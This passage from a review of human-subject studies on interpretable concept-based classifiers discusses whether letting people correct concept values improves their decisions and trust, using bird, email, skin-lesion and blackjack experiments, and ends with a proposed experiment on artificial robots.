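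People clearly aimed their changes at errors, especially on birds, but they left most errors alone, partly because over a third of them never changed a concept. If those people saw the same share of errors as everyone else, the rest changed about a third of the wrong values in emails and half in birds.

Some of the "errors" in the emails were debatable. When two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90% of the values for birds but only 74% for emails. A participant who changes a "correct" value for operational tone may simply understand the term differently. Even a short rule that tests for operational tone would have the same weakness.

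People who changed concepts were 86% accurate on birds, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label. Bogani and colleagues conclude that active interaction is crucial. They acknowledge that people who interact may be more motivated, but argue that motivation can't fully explain the higher accuracy, because excluding inactive people made no comparable difference on emails.

This argument isn't strong. Motivation could easily matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails, which most people can judge anyway. The comparison also excludes the inactive third of one group but keeps similar people in the label-only group, since nobody can tell who there would have clicked. A fairer test compares everyone who could adjust concepts with everyone who could only look at them, because people did not choose which group they were in. The difference is zero points on emails and one point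 on birds. If adjustable concepts help only the 65% who use them, an average gain of one point means about 1.5 points per user, far less than the gap between 79% and 86%. Accuracy was also higher on items where people intervened, but that may be because people change a concept when the photograph is clear enough for them to be sure.

### Doctors and card players

Experiments by Furby and colleagues also failed to show that corrections improve decisions. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven of the participants adjusted the model's concept values, making 93 adjustments between them. The adjustments tended to make the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnosis changed only 14 times and did not become more accurate overall. Participants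 who adjusted concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and the others were right 78.0% of the time.

That model's task predictor was a small neural network, so the doctors couldn't see which concepts mattered. They adjusted some concepts just to find out, and often reversed those changes. A decision tree would have shown them, because changing a concept that isn't on the path can't change the label. This is a good reason to expect trees to make corrections more efficient, though Furby and colleagues didn't test it.

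In their other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw the model's concepts chose better moves than those who saw only its advice (91% against 85% with an accurate model, and 81% against 78% with a less accurate one). Being able to adjust the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 people who could adjust them did so. Each group had just 13 people. Bogani and colleagues also object that the players had to use a continuous slider to set yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card was a ten.

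### Trust

Showing concepts did not make people trust the model more. Bogani and colleagues asked eight questions about trust and found no significant difference between the three kinds of support. People who had changed concepts gave a lower rating than the label-only group on one question, whether the system does better than a novice. The same question stood out in both studies, so the effect may be real. People who have just corrected a model have some reason to be less impressed by it.

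Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject the model's correct predictions. When the model classified a bird correctly, each additional wrong concept shown lowered people's odds of answering correctly by an estimated 28% if they couldn't change the concepts, but not if they could. The evidence is weak because only the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042) and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

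Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. Doctors agreed with its original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they adjusted a concept, compared with 82% of the other images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interventions bring trust closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%. But doctors are more likely to adjust concepts when they already doubt the diagnosis, so the lower agreement may reflect doubts they had before adjusting anything. Agreeing with the model 70% of the time is also useful only if the disagreements fall on the cases it gets wrong.

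### An experiment on rules over concepts

None of these decision studies shows whether people benefit from a tree or a set of rules. Bogani and colleagues used a linear task predictor, and participants judged its concepts without seeing its weights. The instructions for the email study listed the label each concept points to, such as fraud for "time pressure". They also included a warning that the same combination of detected concepts could lead to different labels, because the model also used the strength of each detection. A tree over hard concepts always gives the same label for the same combination, so its users could learn what each combination means.

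The reading experiments did test trees and rules, but they supplied the facts instead of having an encoder detect them, and they mostly did not ask people to make decisions of their own.

The artificial robots of Skirzyński and colleagues would make it possible to test all three abilities together. There are 7,680 robots with nine yes-or-no body parts, and the researchers can choose the rule that determines a robot's type. Psychologists have already used such robots to study how explanations help people learn. An experiment could run as follows:

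1. Teach all participants how each body part bears on a robot's type, so that they have the kind of partial knowledge an expert would bring.
2. Choose rules that a tree and a weighted sum can both express exactly, so that the label is the same whichever one people see. A majority vote over three, five or nine parts works, and needs a tree with 6, 20 or 252 leaves. So does a chain of exceptions ("type A if the feet are pointy, otherwise type B if the head is square, otherwise ..."), which suits a tree better than a sum.
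3. Randomly assign people to no support, the label, the label with concepts, or the label and concepts with one of three additions: the path, the whole tree or the weights.
4. For half of each group, reverse the role of one body part in the model. For everyone, make some of the displayed concept values wrong.
5. Require a random half of the people who see concepts to check at least one before answering, which removes the problem of self-selection.

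The researchers would then ask people to predict the model's output for new robots, report anything wrong with the model, and classify robots themselves. If readable rules help, people who see the path or the tree should identify the reversed body part more often than people who see only concepts, without reporting more faults in intact models. They should also overrule more of the model's wrong labels without overruling more of its correct ones.

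Such an experiment would need about 2,600 judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 83%. That is 260 people judging ten robots each, or more if each person's judgments tend to be similar. Faults in the rules may be easier to study because the differences could be much bigger. Programs can already check a tree against any written requirement, so the most informative faults to plant are ones that break no written requirement and that only a reader with some knowledge of robots would question. A second round with doctors and real images would show whether the results hold for people whose knowledge took years to acquire.
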